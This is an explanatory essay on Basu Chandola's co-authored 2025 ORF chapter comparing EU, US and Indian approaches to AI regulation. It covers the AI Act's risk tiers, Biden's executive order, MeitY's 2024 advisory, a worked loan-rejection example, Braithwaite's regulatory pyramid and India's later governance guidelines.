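# Basu Chandola on EU, US and Indian approaches to AI regulation

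## Who is Basu Chandola, and which three approaches does he compare?

Basu Chandola is an Associate Fellow at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi, and writes on the governance of the digital economy. His subjects include artificial intelligence, data governance, competition law, cybersecurity and digital public infrastructure, according to his ORF profile. He has helped compare India's AI regulation with that of the European Union and the United States. In the period he covers, the EU had just passed a comprehensive AI law, the US relied on company promises and a presidential order, and India had no AI law.

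Chandola has worked in Indian policymaking. While India held the presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies, he was a consultant to its G20 Secretariat under the Ministry of External Affairs and contributed to a set of principles on using data for development. He was later seconded to the secretariat of the India AI Impact Summit, where he did research, drafting and negotiation for the working group on human capital. The summit was the fourth in a yearly series that began in Britain in 2023 (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026, *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*). Its secretariat came under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy. In an interview with CSIS, a Washington think tank, the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, described the ministry as "primarily" a promoter of the AI sector (*Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with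 MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*).

Chandola has therefore worked for the government he writes about, which is relevant when weighing his judgements of MeitY. India offered to host the summit only in February 2025, a month after his main text on regulation appeared, so the secondment could not have influenced that text, though his G20 work came before it.

That text is part of *India's AI Imperative* (2025), a collection of essays by ORF researchers on India's AI capacity and the foreign powers that affect it, edited by Anulekha Nandi, Chandola and Anirban Sarma. Nandi, Chandola and Debajyoti Chakravarty wrote the chapter on regulation, "Strengthening Institutions and Governance: Building India's AI Competencies" (hereafter "the 2025 chapter"). They do not mark who wrote which passage, so its views belong to all three. Chandola also co-wrote the editors' note with Nandi and Sarma, and wrote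 another chapter, "Data as Fuel for AI Aspirations", alone. Other people wrote the chapters on India's relations with the US and the EU.

The 2025 chapter is about ten pages long, mostly on India. It covers foreign rules briefly and requires a good deal of background knowledge.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Lawyers call it horizontal regulation because one law covers AI across all sectors and technologies. It is also risk-based, so the rules are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm. Siddharth Yadav, in the Observer Research Foundation's *The European Union A.I. Act 2024* (2025), thought this tiered scheme could become a template for other states.

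The European Commission, the EU's executive, presents the scheme as four levels of risk. The Act bans uses at the highest level, such as social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour or character and then treats them unfairly because of the rating. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, which companies may sell if they meet a long set of conditions. The third level requires disclosure, so a company with a customer-service chatbot must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine. The lowest level includes spam filters, and the Act adds almost nothing to existing law for these systems.

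Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it serves a purpose listed in an annex to the Act. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. A provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, may exempt a listed system if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile individuals cannot be exempted.

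Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants. Before the first sale, it must set up a process for finding and reducing risks throughout the system's life, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. A person must be able to oversee the system and override it. The company must also make the system suitably accurate and secure against cyberattacks, register it in an EU database, and carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets all these requirements. For hiring software, the company does this check itself. An employer that uses the software has lighter duties. It must follow the company's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs, tell applicants about the system and report serious incidents.

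These duties apply wherever the provider is based, so an Indian firm that sells such software to a German employer has to meet them too. In their editors' note, Nandi and colleagues list this kind of extra-territorial reach as one way foreign centres of regulation exert power over India's plans.

Large general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, fit the four levels badly because the same model can be used both to filter spam and to rank job applicants. The EU wrote separate rules for them. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties in most cases. Stricter rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic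 arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must also test them by deliberately trying to provoke harmful or unintended behavior, assess and reduce the wider risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

A company that engages in a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €70 million. The limits are €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving the authorities misleading information. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower figure in each pair.

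The original timetable phased in these rules over three years. The bans were to take effect on 2 February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, and most other rules, including those for listed high-risk uses, on 2 August 2026. High-risk products under existing safety law had until August 2027. The Commission has since proposed postponing the high-risk rules. When the 2025 chapter came out, the Act was law, but not even its bans applied to companies yet, so anyone judging it then could judge only its design.

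### American promises and a presidential order

The US had no comparable statute. Federal policy rested largely on two initiatives from President Joe Biden's White House. The first was a set of public, voluntary safety commitments, with no legal force, that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made on 21 July 2023. They promised to test new models before release with the help of outside experts, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and with one another. They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft, and to let outsiders report flaws. Finally, they agreed to develop ways of marking AI-made sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, and support research on harms to society. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following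 summer.

Nobody was assigned to check that the commitments were kept, and there was no penalty for breaking them. Those about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank following the EU's negotiations, called the commitments "cold comfort". It had a better opinion of the binding American order that followed, because the order showed the EU that it would not be alone in restricting advanced AI.

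The strongest part of the Executive Order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Vivek Mishra and Pankaj Fanase explained for the Observer Research Foundation that companies developing foundation models that could endanger national security had to notify the government during training and share their safety-test results.

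The order based its reporting requirements on computing power. Until the Commerce Department set a better definition, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The general threshold was ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's rules on systemic risk, but its developer would not have to report it to the US government.

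Companies above the threshold had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how they protected them, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, the order itself named the most important dangers, including models that could make it easier to build biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy themselves. The order didn't set a standard that models had to meet in the tests. A company whose model did badly had to report the result, but the reporting rule gave officials no power to stop the release.

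The rest of the order set tasks for government agencies. Mishra and Fanase mention standards for screening orders of synthetic biological material, methods for authenticating content, a programme to find and fix weaknesses in critical software, and a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. Other parts dealt with discrimination by algorithms and the effects of AI on workers. Some in the industry thought even this went too far. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, feared that government oversight would stifle innovation. Jon Schweppe, of the American Principles Project, wanted private rather than government oversight, with heavy liability for developers.

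An executive order is weaker than a statute, largely regardless of its content. It is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use it to exercise powers that Congress has already granted, but not to create new offences, set new fines or appropriate money. Any successor can cancel it with a signature, as Donald Trump did with Biden's on 20 January 2025. Mishra and Fanase noted at the outset that Biden was relying on executive authority because Congress had been unable to legislate on digital harms, and they doubted how far the private sector would comply. They also expected agencies to struggle to hire AI experts at private-sector salaries.

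None of this analysis is Chandola's. Mishra and Fanase discuss the 2023 Executive Order in the opening chapter of *India's AI Imperative*, but Chandola and his co-authors do not discuss it in the body of their 2025 chapter.

### India before an AI law

India had even less binding law on AI, though it had produced many non-binding policy papers. Nandi and colleagues begin their timeline in 2018, when the government set up a task force and several committees, and its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, published a national strategy. In 2021 NITI Aayog published seven principles for responsible AI, including safety, equality, privacy and accountability. A MeitY committee on security, law and ethics recommended flexible principles to guide companies in regulating themselves.

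The government then seemed to take conflicting positions on regulating AI. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law" on AI or regulating its growth. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) compares this statement with MeitY's blueprint for a new Digital India Act. The blueprint, from around the same time, referred expressly to regulating high-risk AI systems. The proposed act was to replace the Information Technology Act of 2000, which dates from a time when social media and AI were far less developed, as the Essex Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work points out.

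The blueprint was fairly ambitious on AI. According to Nandi and colleagues, it covered a definition of high-risk AI, a legal framework for testing regulatory models, algorithmic accountability, and assessments of "zero-day" threats, meaning software flaws that attackers find before the maker does. It also raised the question of a safe harbour for AI intermediaries, which would protect them from liability for what others do on their services. But there had been little progress towards an act when the chapter appeared.

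In the summer of 2023, official statements shifted again, towards what Mehra (2023) describes as a "risk-based, no-harm" approach. In *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Anurag Mehra, who teaches at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, argued that the government should not hurry because a comprehensive law would soon be out of date. The telecoms regulator took the opposite view that July and recommended a statutory authority for AI, which the government did not create. Parliament passed a data protection law in August 2023, but the government had still not brought it into force when the 2025 chapter came out.

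The most direct intervention came on 1 March 2024, when MeitY issued an advisory that, among other things, told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. Since every large language model makes mistakes, "unreliable" could have covered all of them. Start-ups protested, and within days a minister said the rule was meant only for large platforms. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and instead required platforms to label such models as possibly fallible.

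Nandi and colleagues report that the advisory required platforms to prevent unlawful uses, bias and interference with elections, and to warn users that AI output may be unreliable. They note that MeitY revised it, but they leave out the permission rule. The omission is a pity in a chapter on finding the right approach to regulation, because the two weeks in March are the clearest case of the Indian government trying a strict rule and backing away from it. An advisory is also a weak instrument. Parliament never voted on this one, and MeitY tied it to the care that platforms must already take under the Information Technology Act to keep their immunity for users' content.

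Outside observers criticized India's approach. Singh and Giridhar (2024), in *From Brussels to New Delhi*, called it "reactive and ad-hoc" and noted that advisories were the closest the government had come to putting its ideas on AI governance into practice. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that India's position had oscillated since 2022, causing some confusion. The 2025 chapter similarly describes a policy that has gone back and forth between "hands-off" and interventionist.

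Where the government did act steadily was in building capacity. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of more than 100 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) for computing power, data, skills and start-ups, and in October the government announced three AI centres, for health care, farming and sustainable cities. The search for a regulatory model went on alongside, and for a while it pointed towards Washington. India had looked to the 2023 Executive Order as a pattern for its own framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which warned in January 2025 that the order's expected repeal might force a rethink. (The government has since settled on principles in place of a statute, as the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) show.)

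## How does Chandola distinguish the EU, US and Indian approaches?

The comparison in the 2025 chapter is short. Nandi and colleagues compare the US, China and India by who drives innovation, and the EU and China by the form of their rules. They compare India with both the EU and the US in only one sentence, where they write that India, unlike the other two, "does not want to heavily regulate AI". This claim matters most to the case for a separate Indian approach, but it has the least support in the comparison.

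### Who drives innovation

Nandi and colleagues describe American AI as market-led. In their account, a few technology companies came to dominate social media and other online services, which gave them access to vast amounts of user-posted material. AI models need data on that scale, so these companies had an advantage in developing AI. They went on to produce the large language models behind generative AI.

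This fits Google and Meta better than OpenAI or Anthropic, neither of which owned a social network when it built its first models. They needed money and computing power, which Microsoft, Amazon and Google supplied. Nandi, writing alone in the book's chapter on computing, argues more convincingly that companies that own cloud infrastructure have an unfair advantage in training and deploying their own models.

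In China, by contrast, the state leads. Nandi and colleagues describe a national task force of leading companies, each with its own field: Tencent in computer vision, Baidu in self-driving cars and SenseTime in facial recognition. Smaller firms are supposed to get the technology from these companies cheaply. This account comes from a 2021 article in the journal *Strategy Science* and was already dated when they used it. In the month their chapter appeared, DeepSeek, a hedge fund offshoot that was not on the list, startled the American industry.

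They put India between the two, with a balance of state and market. Their example is digital public infrastructure, shared digital systems that the state sponsors and private companies build on. The best known are Aadhaar, the national digital identity, and UPI, a payment network that lets customers of different banks and apps pay one another instantly. Neither is an AI system, but the IndiaAI Mission follows a similar plan. The government pays up to half the cost of computing power and works with private companies to provide it.

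Balance is therefore a fair description of Indian policy. It is harder to tell whether that policy produces much AI, because Nandi and colleagues name no Indian model that came out of it. Nandi's computing chapter does mention one project, in which AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, worked with the start-up Sarvam AI on a language model. They used a state computing centre's machines and grants from philanthropies and companies.

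### The concentration of power

Nandi and colleagues worry about how much power the American model leaves in a few hands. They point to US export controls that keep advanced AI chips from China, and conclude that countries of the Global South with AI ambitions need partners and could suffer from this concentration. They don't explain how, but an Indian start-up, for example, might build a medical chatbot on an American company's model and run it in an American company's data centre, on American-designed chips. Its suppliers can raise their prices or change their terms, and the US government can tell them whom to serve.

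The US has far more AI chips and funding than India. Nandi reports that Meta planned to have 600,000 GPUs (the chips that train and run most AI models) by 2025, when India's national target was 10,000. Siddharth Yadav, writing for ORF Middle East (2026), puts the Indian programme's total at roughly 34,000, still a small fraction of Meta's planned number. He also reports that the US attracted $285.9 billion of the $344.7 billion in private AI investment worldwide in 2025, or about 83 per cent. The IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget is less than 0.5 per cent of the US figure.

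Events in 2026 bore out the warning, though the American government acted more than the companies did. In late May, according to Yadav, India joined the small group of countries with access to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its Claude Mythos model to secure software. On 12 June the White House ordered Anthropic to restrict Mythos and its commercial version, Fable, to Americans, on grounds of national security. The order showed India how quickly Washington could cut off access to a model that no Indian company could replace.

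Yadav thinks countries like India have some leverage as customers. India has around 100 million ChatGPT users and is OpenAI's second-largest market. But he concedes that revenue per user is higher in North America and Europe, so having many users doesn't amount to market power.

### The form of the rules

Nandi and colleagues contrast the EU's horizontal law with China's vertical approach, which has separate rules for particular kinds of AI. China's rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, those for deepfakes and similar synthetic media in January 2023, and those for generative AI services in August 2023.

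Officials can write a vertical rule quickly and precisely because they know which technology it covers, but they need another rule when a new technology arrives, and a company whose product combines several technologies has to follow several sets of rules. A horizontal law covers new products from the start, but it has to use general terms such as "significant risk", which regulators and courts must then interpret. The EU and China both mix the two forms. The EU added separate rules for general-purpose models to its horizontal law, and several of China's vertical rules use a common registry of algorithms.

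The US doesn't fit either label well, which may be why Nandi and colleagues leave it out here. It mostly regulates AI according to the sector in which it is used. A lender answers to financial regulators and a maker of diagnostic software to the Food and Drug Administration, whatever technology their products use. The Jackson School of International Studies at the University of Washington calls this a sector-specific approach with voluntary guidance. *State of AI Governance 2024* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, likewise describes the US as relying on existing regulators and adding AI-specific considerations to their work. It notes that several states have also passed their own AI rules, on matters such as consumer protection and algorithmic discrimination.

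Nandi and colleagues treat India as undecided, but their timeline includes several steps that resemble the US approach. India's securities regulator issued a circular in 2019 on how mutual funds should report their use of AI. In 2024, the competition authority invited proposals for a market study of AI in April, and the central bank published a report on AI in Indian banks in October. With no AI statute and several sector regulators examining AI in their own fields, India in 2024 resembled the US more than the EU or China. This makes it even more surprising that Nandi and colleagues group the US with the EU when discussing how heavily each regulates.

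### Did the US regulate AI heavily?

Nandi and colleagues take the grouping from Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY. In October 2024 the Indian news site Medianama reported his view that heavy regulation like that in the US and Europe was "not the way to go" for India. They cite the report in an endnote, but in the text they present his opinion as a fact about three jurisdictions. His remark is good evidence of what the Indian government wanted, but poor evidence of how the US regulated AI. They offer no other evidence of US regulation and don't name any American rules.

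The statement also fits poorly with their description of a market-led US, although the two don't strictly contradict each other, since a market-led industry can face heavy regulation, as American drug companies do. But readers who have just learned that the market produced the American giants need to know which rules burdened them, and the chapter doesn't mention the obvious candidate, the 2023 Executive Order.

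Other writers for Chandola's think tank, the Observer Research Foundation, saw the 2023 Executive Order differently. In a May 2024 report, Luthra and Altshuler wrote that the US was reluctant to impose overarching federal rules on AI and preferred industry guidelines and self-regulation. Their main example was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. They gave the order as another example of this "hands-off regulatory philosophy". Mishra and Fanase, in the opening chapter of the book that Chandola co-edited, wrote instead that the US was leading through "legislative frameworks", and recommended American and European law as templates for India. Their two examples were the order, which is not legislation, and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which mainly organises federal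 research.

Within about eight months, ORF published three accounts that variously described the US as hands-off, as a heavy regulator and as a legislative model. Outside ORF, Pouget (2023) took Biden's order as a sign that Washington was an active partner in regulating advanced AI, in *Biden's AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU*.

Much of the disagreement arises because Pouget was writing about the most advanced models, where the order did have force, while Luthra and Altshuler were describing the economy as a whole. The order required reports only from the few companies that might train extremely large models, and it gave its other tasks to federal agencies. Almost no other American business had new duties under it. On either reading, the US had nothing close to the EU's AI Act. The Indian government did not always regard the order as excessive, since it had been looking to it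 as a template for its own framework.

### One rejected loan under three sets of rules

An ordinary use of AI is a fairer test of the minister's claim, as in this example, which is not from the 2025 chapter. A bank trains a model on its past loans to estimate each applicant's risk of default, and rejects anyone above 8 per cent. Late in 2024 a woman applies for a small personal loan. The model estimates her risk at 9 per cent, and the bank rejects her without anyone reading her application. The example is realistic for India too, where banks increasingly rely on machine learning for credit scoring, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

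If the bank is in Germany, the AI Act lists its model as high-risk. The bank will have to meet the many conditions for such systems and assess the model's effect on people's fundamental rights, which the Act requires of few private companies. But none of these duties applied in 2024. The applicant's protection came from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Schufa, a German credit agency, which had argued that it only produced scores and left the decisions to lenders. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it. Our bank both scores and decides, so the rule clearly covers it. It needs a legal ground, such as the applicant's explicit consent, and she can ask for a person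 to review the decision and contest the result.

If the bank is American, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 matters far more than the 2023 Executive Order. A credit model needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power that triggered the order's reporting duty, and on lending the order only encouraged regulators to consider requiring checks for bias. The Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and it entitles a rejected applicant to specific reasons. The bank must name the factors that counted against her, such as a short time in her present job, rather than just say her score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, warned lenders in 2022 and 2023 that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving these reasons. The applicant can also sue if she suspects discrimination.

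An Indian bank had the fewest rules to follow. India had no law specific to AI, as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024) confirms. The Reserve Bank of India's fair practices code required lenders to give the main reasons for a rejection in writing and barred discrimination based on sex, caste or religion, but it set no standard for how specific the reasons had to be when a model made the decision. Parliament had passed a data protection act, but it was not yet in force and contains no general right to human review. In August 2024 the Reserve Bank published draft principles for the models that lenders use in credit decisions.

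MeitY's advisory of March 2024 did not help her either, because MeitY had written it for online platforms. *One Year On from Schufa and MEITY*, by the Indian think tank Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, compares the advisory with the Schufa ruling and finds that India still lacked a clear strategy. The two texts show how much the systems differed, since a court had just expanded a right that European applicants held, while the Indian ministry had told a different industry to take care.

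For this loan, Vaishnaw was right to put the US with Europe. An American bank faced stricter rules than an Indian one, and perhaps stricter rules than a German one on giving reasons for a rejection. But the American rules came from a civil rights campaign of the 1970s and had nothing to do with AI policy. Nandi and colleagues could have used these rules to defend their sentence, but they would have had to look beyond AI law. The lesson for India would then have been that a country can protect people from bad automated decisions without an AI act if its older laws on lending, employment and discrimination are strong enough.

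### What has changed since January 2025

The American side of the contrast went out of date in the month the chapter appeared, when Donald Trump revoked the 2023 Executive Order. The Carnegie Endowment had expected deregulation meant to spur innovation, and noted predictions that a hands-off policy at home would accompany stronger export controls and more military use of AI. Yadav called the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 "openly deregulatory".

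The Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026) describes the states as the main regulators of AI in the US, with a patchwork of laws across the country. California's law on frontier models, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The largest of these developers must publish their safety frameworks. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

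After the June 2026 order to Anthropic, even "deregulatory" is too simple a label for federal policy. Biden's rule had only required companies to report on powerful models. Trump's White House removed rules meant to make AI safer for the public, then used a far stronger power for national security by deciding who could use one such model. Neither Vaishnaw's "heavy regulation" nor Luthra and Altshuler's "hands-off" describes both actions.

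The EU has moved the other way. In February 2025, soon after Vice-President J.D. Vance criticised European regulation, the Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive, according to the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy. The directive would have made it easier for people to claim damages for harm caused by AI. Industry and some member states pressed for simpler rules, and in May 2026 the EU's governments and Parliament agreed on a package postponing the main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Credit scoring is in the earlier group, so the German bank has until December 2027, 16 months longer than the Act first allowed. The EU still has by far the most comprehensive law of the three, but its heaviest duties, which an Indian minister most likely had in mind in 2024, do not yet apply.

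India at first followed the approach that Nandi and colleagues had described. It published governance guidelines in late 2025, and Amlan Mohanty, one of their lead authors, told the German broadcaster DW that they favoured "self-regulation and voluntary measures", unlike the EU's strict obligations, and that the approach also differed from those of China and the US. The government then began to change its mind, which Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, attributes partly to American restrictions on advanced models that had shaken India's confidence in industry self-regulation. By September 2026 the government was saying that India might need a dedicated AI law, according to Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, and Organiser published *India moves to regulate AI, deepfakes* (2026) in October. Pattanaik wants the law to borrow the EU's risk-based design and to hold the state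 to the same standard as business.

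## What does Chandola think India should adopt, avoid and build for itself?

Nandi and colleagues end the 2025 chapter by recommending that India set up a central AI regulator, harmonise its many policies, find a regulatory approach that suits Indian conditions, and use foreign partnerships to get what it lacks, such as computing power. They take the idea of a regulator from Spain and keep part of the EU's risk-based method. They also ask for a stable and predictable policy, which India had lacked. Each recommendation is only a paragraph long, so readers must turn to the cited works for much of the detail. Chandola's own chapter on data is more specific about what India should build for itself.

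### The objection to risk levels

Nandi and colleagues accept that the EU's risk-based approach has gained support since the AI Act became law. But they think it can be "prone to ambiguities", because regulators may interpret its categories differently.

They give no example, but suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications by language before recruiters read them. Recruitment software is high-risk under the Act unless it performs only a narrow procedural task. One country's regulator might accept that sorting by language is such a task, while another's might find that applications in minority languages end up at the bottom of the pile and treat the software as high-risk. India could have the same problem if its banking, insurance and telecoms regulators each decided what counts as high risk.

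Nandi and colleagues want India to keep risk-based regulation but combine it with responsive regulation, which starts with support and persuasion and moves to heavier sanctions only when these fail. They mention a "pyramid of support and sanctions" without explaining it, and cite an ORF report, *Moving Horizons* (2024), by Saran, Nandi and Patil. Chandola did not write that report, so although he has endorsed its model in outline, the details are not his.

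### From persuasion to shutdown

The pyramid comes from the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. A regulator settles most cases at the base by talking to companies and helping them comply. Fewer cases need warnings or fines, and very few reach the top, where the regulator shuts a business down.

Saran and colleagues adapt this to AI. Regulators first work out what the problem is, whom it affects and which department should deal with it. They then map the risks by severity, cause and effect, and decide which companies are responsible for what. For support, governments, businesses, users and academics then agree on guidance and standards that companies can use to show what they have done to reduce harm, and revise these as the technology changes.

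Sanctions follow only if a company still falls short. Depending on how serious the risk is, the company can first regulate itself. If that fails, industry and professional bodies step in, followed by the government regulator responsible for the issue. The last resort is to shut the system down. Saran and colleagues call this "networked escalation", a term they take from Braithwaite's work on developing economies. They expect companies to cooperate more readily knowing that the government can escalate. A state that lacks the staff to confront a huge foreign company alone can enlist other organisations at each step.

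Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, mentions a 14-year-old in New Delhi whose anxiety attack ChatGPT reportedly mistook for a gastric infection. Under the pyramid, OpenAI might first have the chance to correct such errors itself. If the errors continued, a medical or software association could set a standard for health advice and test chatbots against it. The health ministry or MeitY could then order changes, and finally the government could block the service.

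India showed that it can block a popular app when it banned TikTok in 2020, though it did so on national security grounds after a border clash with China. Blocking a chatbot as popular in India as ChatGPT because it gives poor medical advice would be far more drastic relative to the problem. India would therefore have to rely mostly on the steps between self-regulation and shutdown.

Saran and colleagues also suggest that AI go through controlled trials and then population-scale testing before commercial use, as Covid-19 vaccines had to even while people were dying. This fits badly with the pyramid, which starts with self-regulation, because companies would have to pass tests before they could sell anything. India could use both methods, with compulsory tests for the most dangerous systems and the pyramid for the rest, but it would then need to classify systems by risk, as the EU does.

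### Does the pyramid avoid the same objection?

The pyramid still requires regulators to judge how severe a risk is in order to know where to start, and then whether self-regulation has failed and how far to escalate. Saran and colleagues acknowledge that tolerance for risk differs between countries and sectors and that regulators interpret principles differently. If anything, the pyramid gives officials more discretion than the EU's list does. Responsive regulation is designed so that two companies with identical products can be treated differently if one cooperated and the other didn't.

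That discretion may worry Indian businesses. For *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024), Amlan Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu of Carnegie India, a New Delhi think tank, interviewed 17 officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars about AI rules. They report that some executives feared the "psychological costs" of new regulation and pointed to the Apprentices Act of 1961, which gives officials wide powers to impose fines.

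A better defence of the pyramid, which Nandi and colleagues don't make, is that it makes mistakes easier to correct. A regulator that has been too lenient with a company can move to the next step, while a use that the EU wrongly left off its list stays off until the Commission amends the list. But regulators can correct mistakes only if they find out about them. Nandi and colleagues say the pyramid needs "institutional and technical capacity", which Mohanty and Sahu's interviewees thought the Indian government lacked. They complained of too little technical expertise, late or unclear guidance, weak powers of investigation, inconsistent enforcement and poor ways for people to seek redress.

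The industry bodies may be weaker still. Mohanty and Sahu advise India not to use co-regulation, in which the state endorses or supervises rules that an industry helps write, until co-regulation has worked in another field. The government had rejected several such proposals from online gaming companies and left the sector without rules. Among professional bodies, Malhotra cites the corruption in the Medical Council of India, which used to regulate doctors and no longer exists. If bodies like these cannot do their part, the pyramid has little between a company's promises and an order from the state.

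### A central regulator

Nandi and colleagues recommend that India model its AI regulator on Spain's, describing Spain as one of the first countries to set up a supervisory body for AI. The Spanish agency oversees and regulates AI, coordinates other authorities, provides training, raises public awareness and runs regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under official supervision. Spain created it in August 2023, a year before the AI Act came into force, so that an enforcer would be ready for the new law. India had no AI law, so a similar agency there would have had no powers to enforce one. The recommendation therefore makes sense only if India also passes a statute or gives the agency powers under an existing one, which Nandi and colleagues don't discuss.

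Earlier Indian policy papers had proposed separate institutions for parts of the field, such as data. Nandi and colleagues argue for a central body because AI has general uses across sectors, and they think somebody has to coordinate the whole field, check and enforce compliance, and decide disputes.

The argument is stronger for some of these tasks than for others. A bank, a hospital and a recruiter may all build on the same language model. If each sector's regulator tests it separately, each must hire people with the skills to do so, and they may all fail to notice that the same fault appears in every sector. A central body could test the model once and share the results. It would be less suited to deciding how many errors are acceptable in loan decisions or cancer scans, which requires knowledge of banking or medicine. Even the EU mostly leaves banks' AI to financial supervisors. An agency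 that both enforced the rules and decided disputes would also be judging its own cases.

None of the industry representatives Mohanty and Sahu interviewed wanted a comprehensive AI law, and most people from civil society agreed that India should do without one for now. Lawyers were divided. The common view was that existing laws could deal with many of the risks. For example, rules against impersonation already cover some deepfakes, and consumer law covers false claims about what an AI product can do. Mohanty and Sahu want sector regulators to lead, MeitY to set minimum requirements for everyone, and the Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat to coordinate.

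This only partly rejects Nandi and colleagues' proposal. Mohanty and Sahu also think enforcement should be independent, and they suggest strengthening it by giving MeitY more resources or by creating a new regulator to enforce the Information Technology Act and oversee AI. They also want India to consider new rights, including compensation for the misuse of AI and a right to object to automated decisions. The 17 interviews with unnamed experts are better evidence of what informed people in Delhi thought in 2024 than of what the public needed.

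### The 2025 guidelines

MeitY took much the same view when it published its AI governance guidelines on 5 November 2025. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that in December the government told the upper house of Parliament that existing laws and sector regulators could deal with many of the risks, and that it saw no need for a single law at that stage. Mohanty was a lead author of the guidelines, so their agreement with Carnegie India is not independent support. A year before they were published, he and Sahu had recommended self-regulation for "at least" six to twelve months, and that period was almost over when MeitY decided to continue with self-regulation.

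Instead of a regulator, the India AI Governance Guidelines propose an AI Governance Group and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee for strategic oversight, and an AI Safety Institute for technical validation and research. The government has since set up the expert committee and a group called AIGEG. AIGEG is to coordinate policy between ministries, study the effects of AI on jobs, draw up a ten-year plan and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" or "defer". But *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that AIGEG excludes the sector regulators, among them the Reserve Bank and the telecoms and competition authorities.

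That omission is strange because the system relies on those regulators. The group does part of the coordinating that Nandi and colleagues had in mind, but not the enforcement. It also has to decide which uses to defer, so it still faces the problem of interpreting risk, in a different form.

Malhotra's main criticism is that companies' promises will not protect people unless someone can check them. The guidelines rely on voluntary commitments, self-certification, transparency reports and outside audits, but she finds no clear audit rules or independent oversight of auditors. Companies that deploy AI can also choose how to handle complaints, so people harmed by an AI system cannot know in advance what process or remedy to expect. She cites a review of the White House's voluntary commitments, which found that companies did more red-teaming and watermarking but made little progress on consumer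 protection or the use of personal data without consent.

These gaps would also stop the pyramid from working. A regulator is supposed to escalate when self-regulation fails, but without audits and complaints it may never learn of the failure. MeitY proposed a national database of AI incidents, and Malhotra wants reporting to it to be compulsory and public. Such reporting would probably do more for responsive regulation in India than another committee, because it would give officials evidence of which companies had broken their promises.

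### Joined-up policy and foreign partners

Nandi and colleagues' vaguest recommendation is to harmonise policy. They observe that some Indian policy documents prioritise economic growth while others prioritise national security or the development of the AI industry, and that separate government missions deal with AI, supercomputing and semiconductors. They want to distinguish considerations that apply to every sector from those specific to one.

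In practice, this could mean a common definition of high-risk AI and a single form for reporting incidents, while the Reserve Bank and the health ministry set their own limits on errors. The three missions could also plan together, so that the semiconductor programme took account of the chips the AI mission needs. One reason to pay attention to such practical matters is Nandi's report, in her chapter on computing, that AIRAWAT, a state supercomputer meant for AI, had recently suffered data loss and a maintenance failure.

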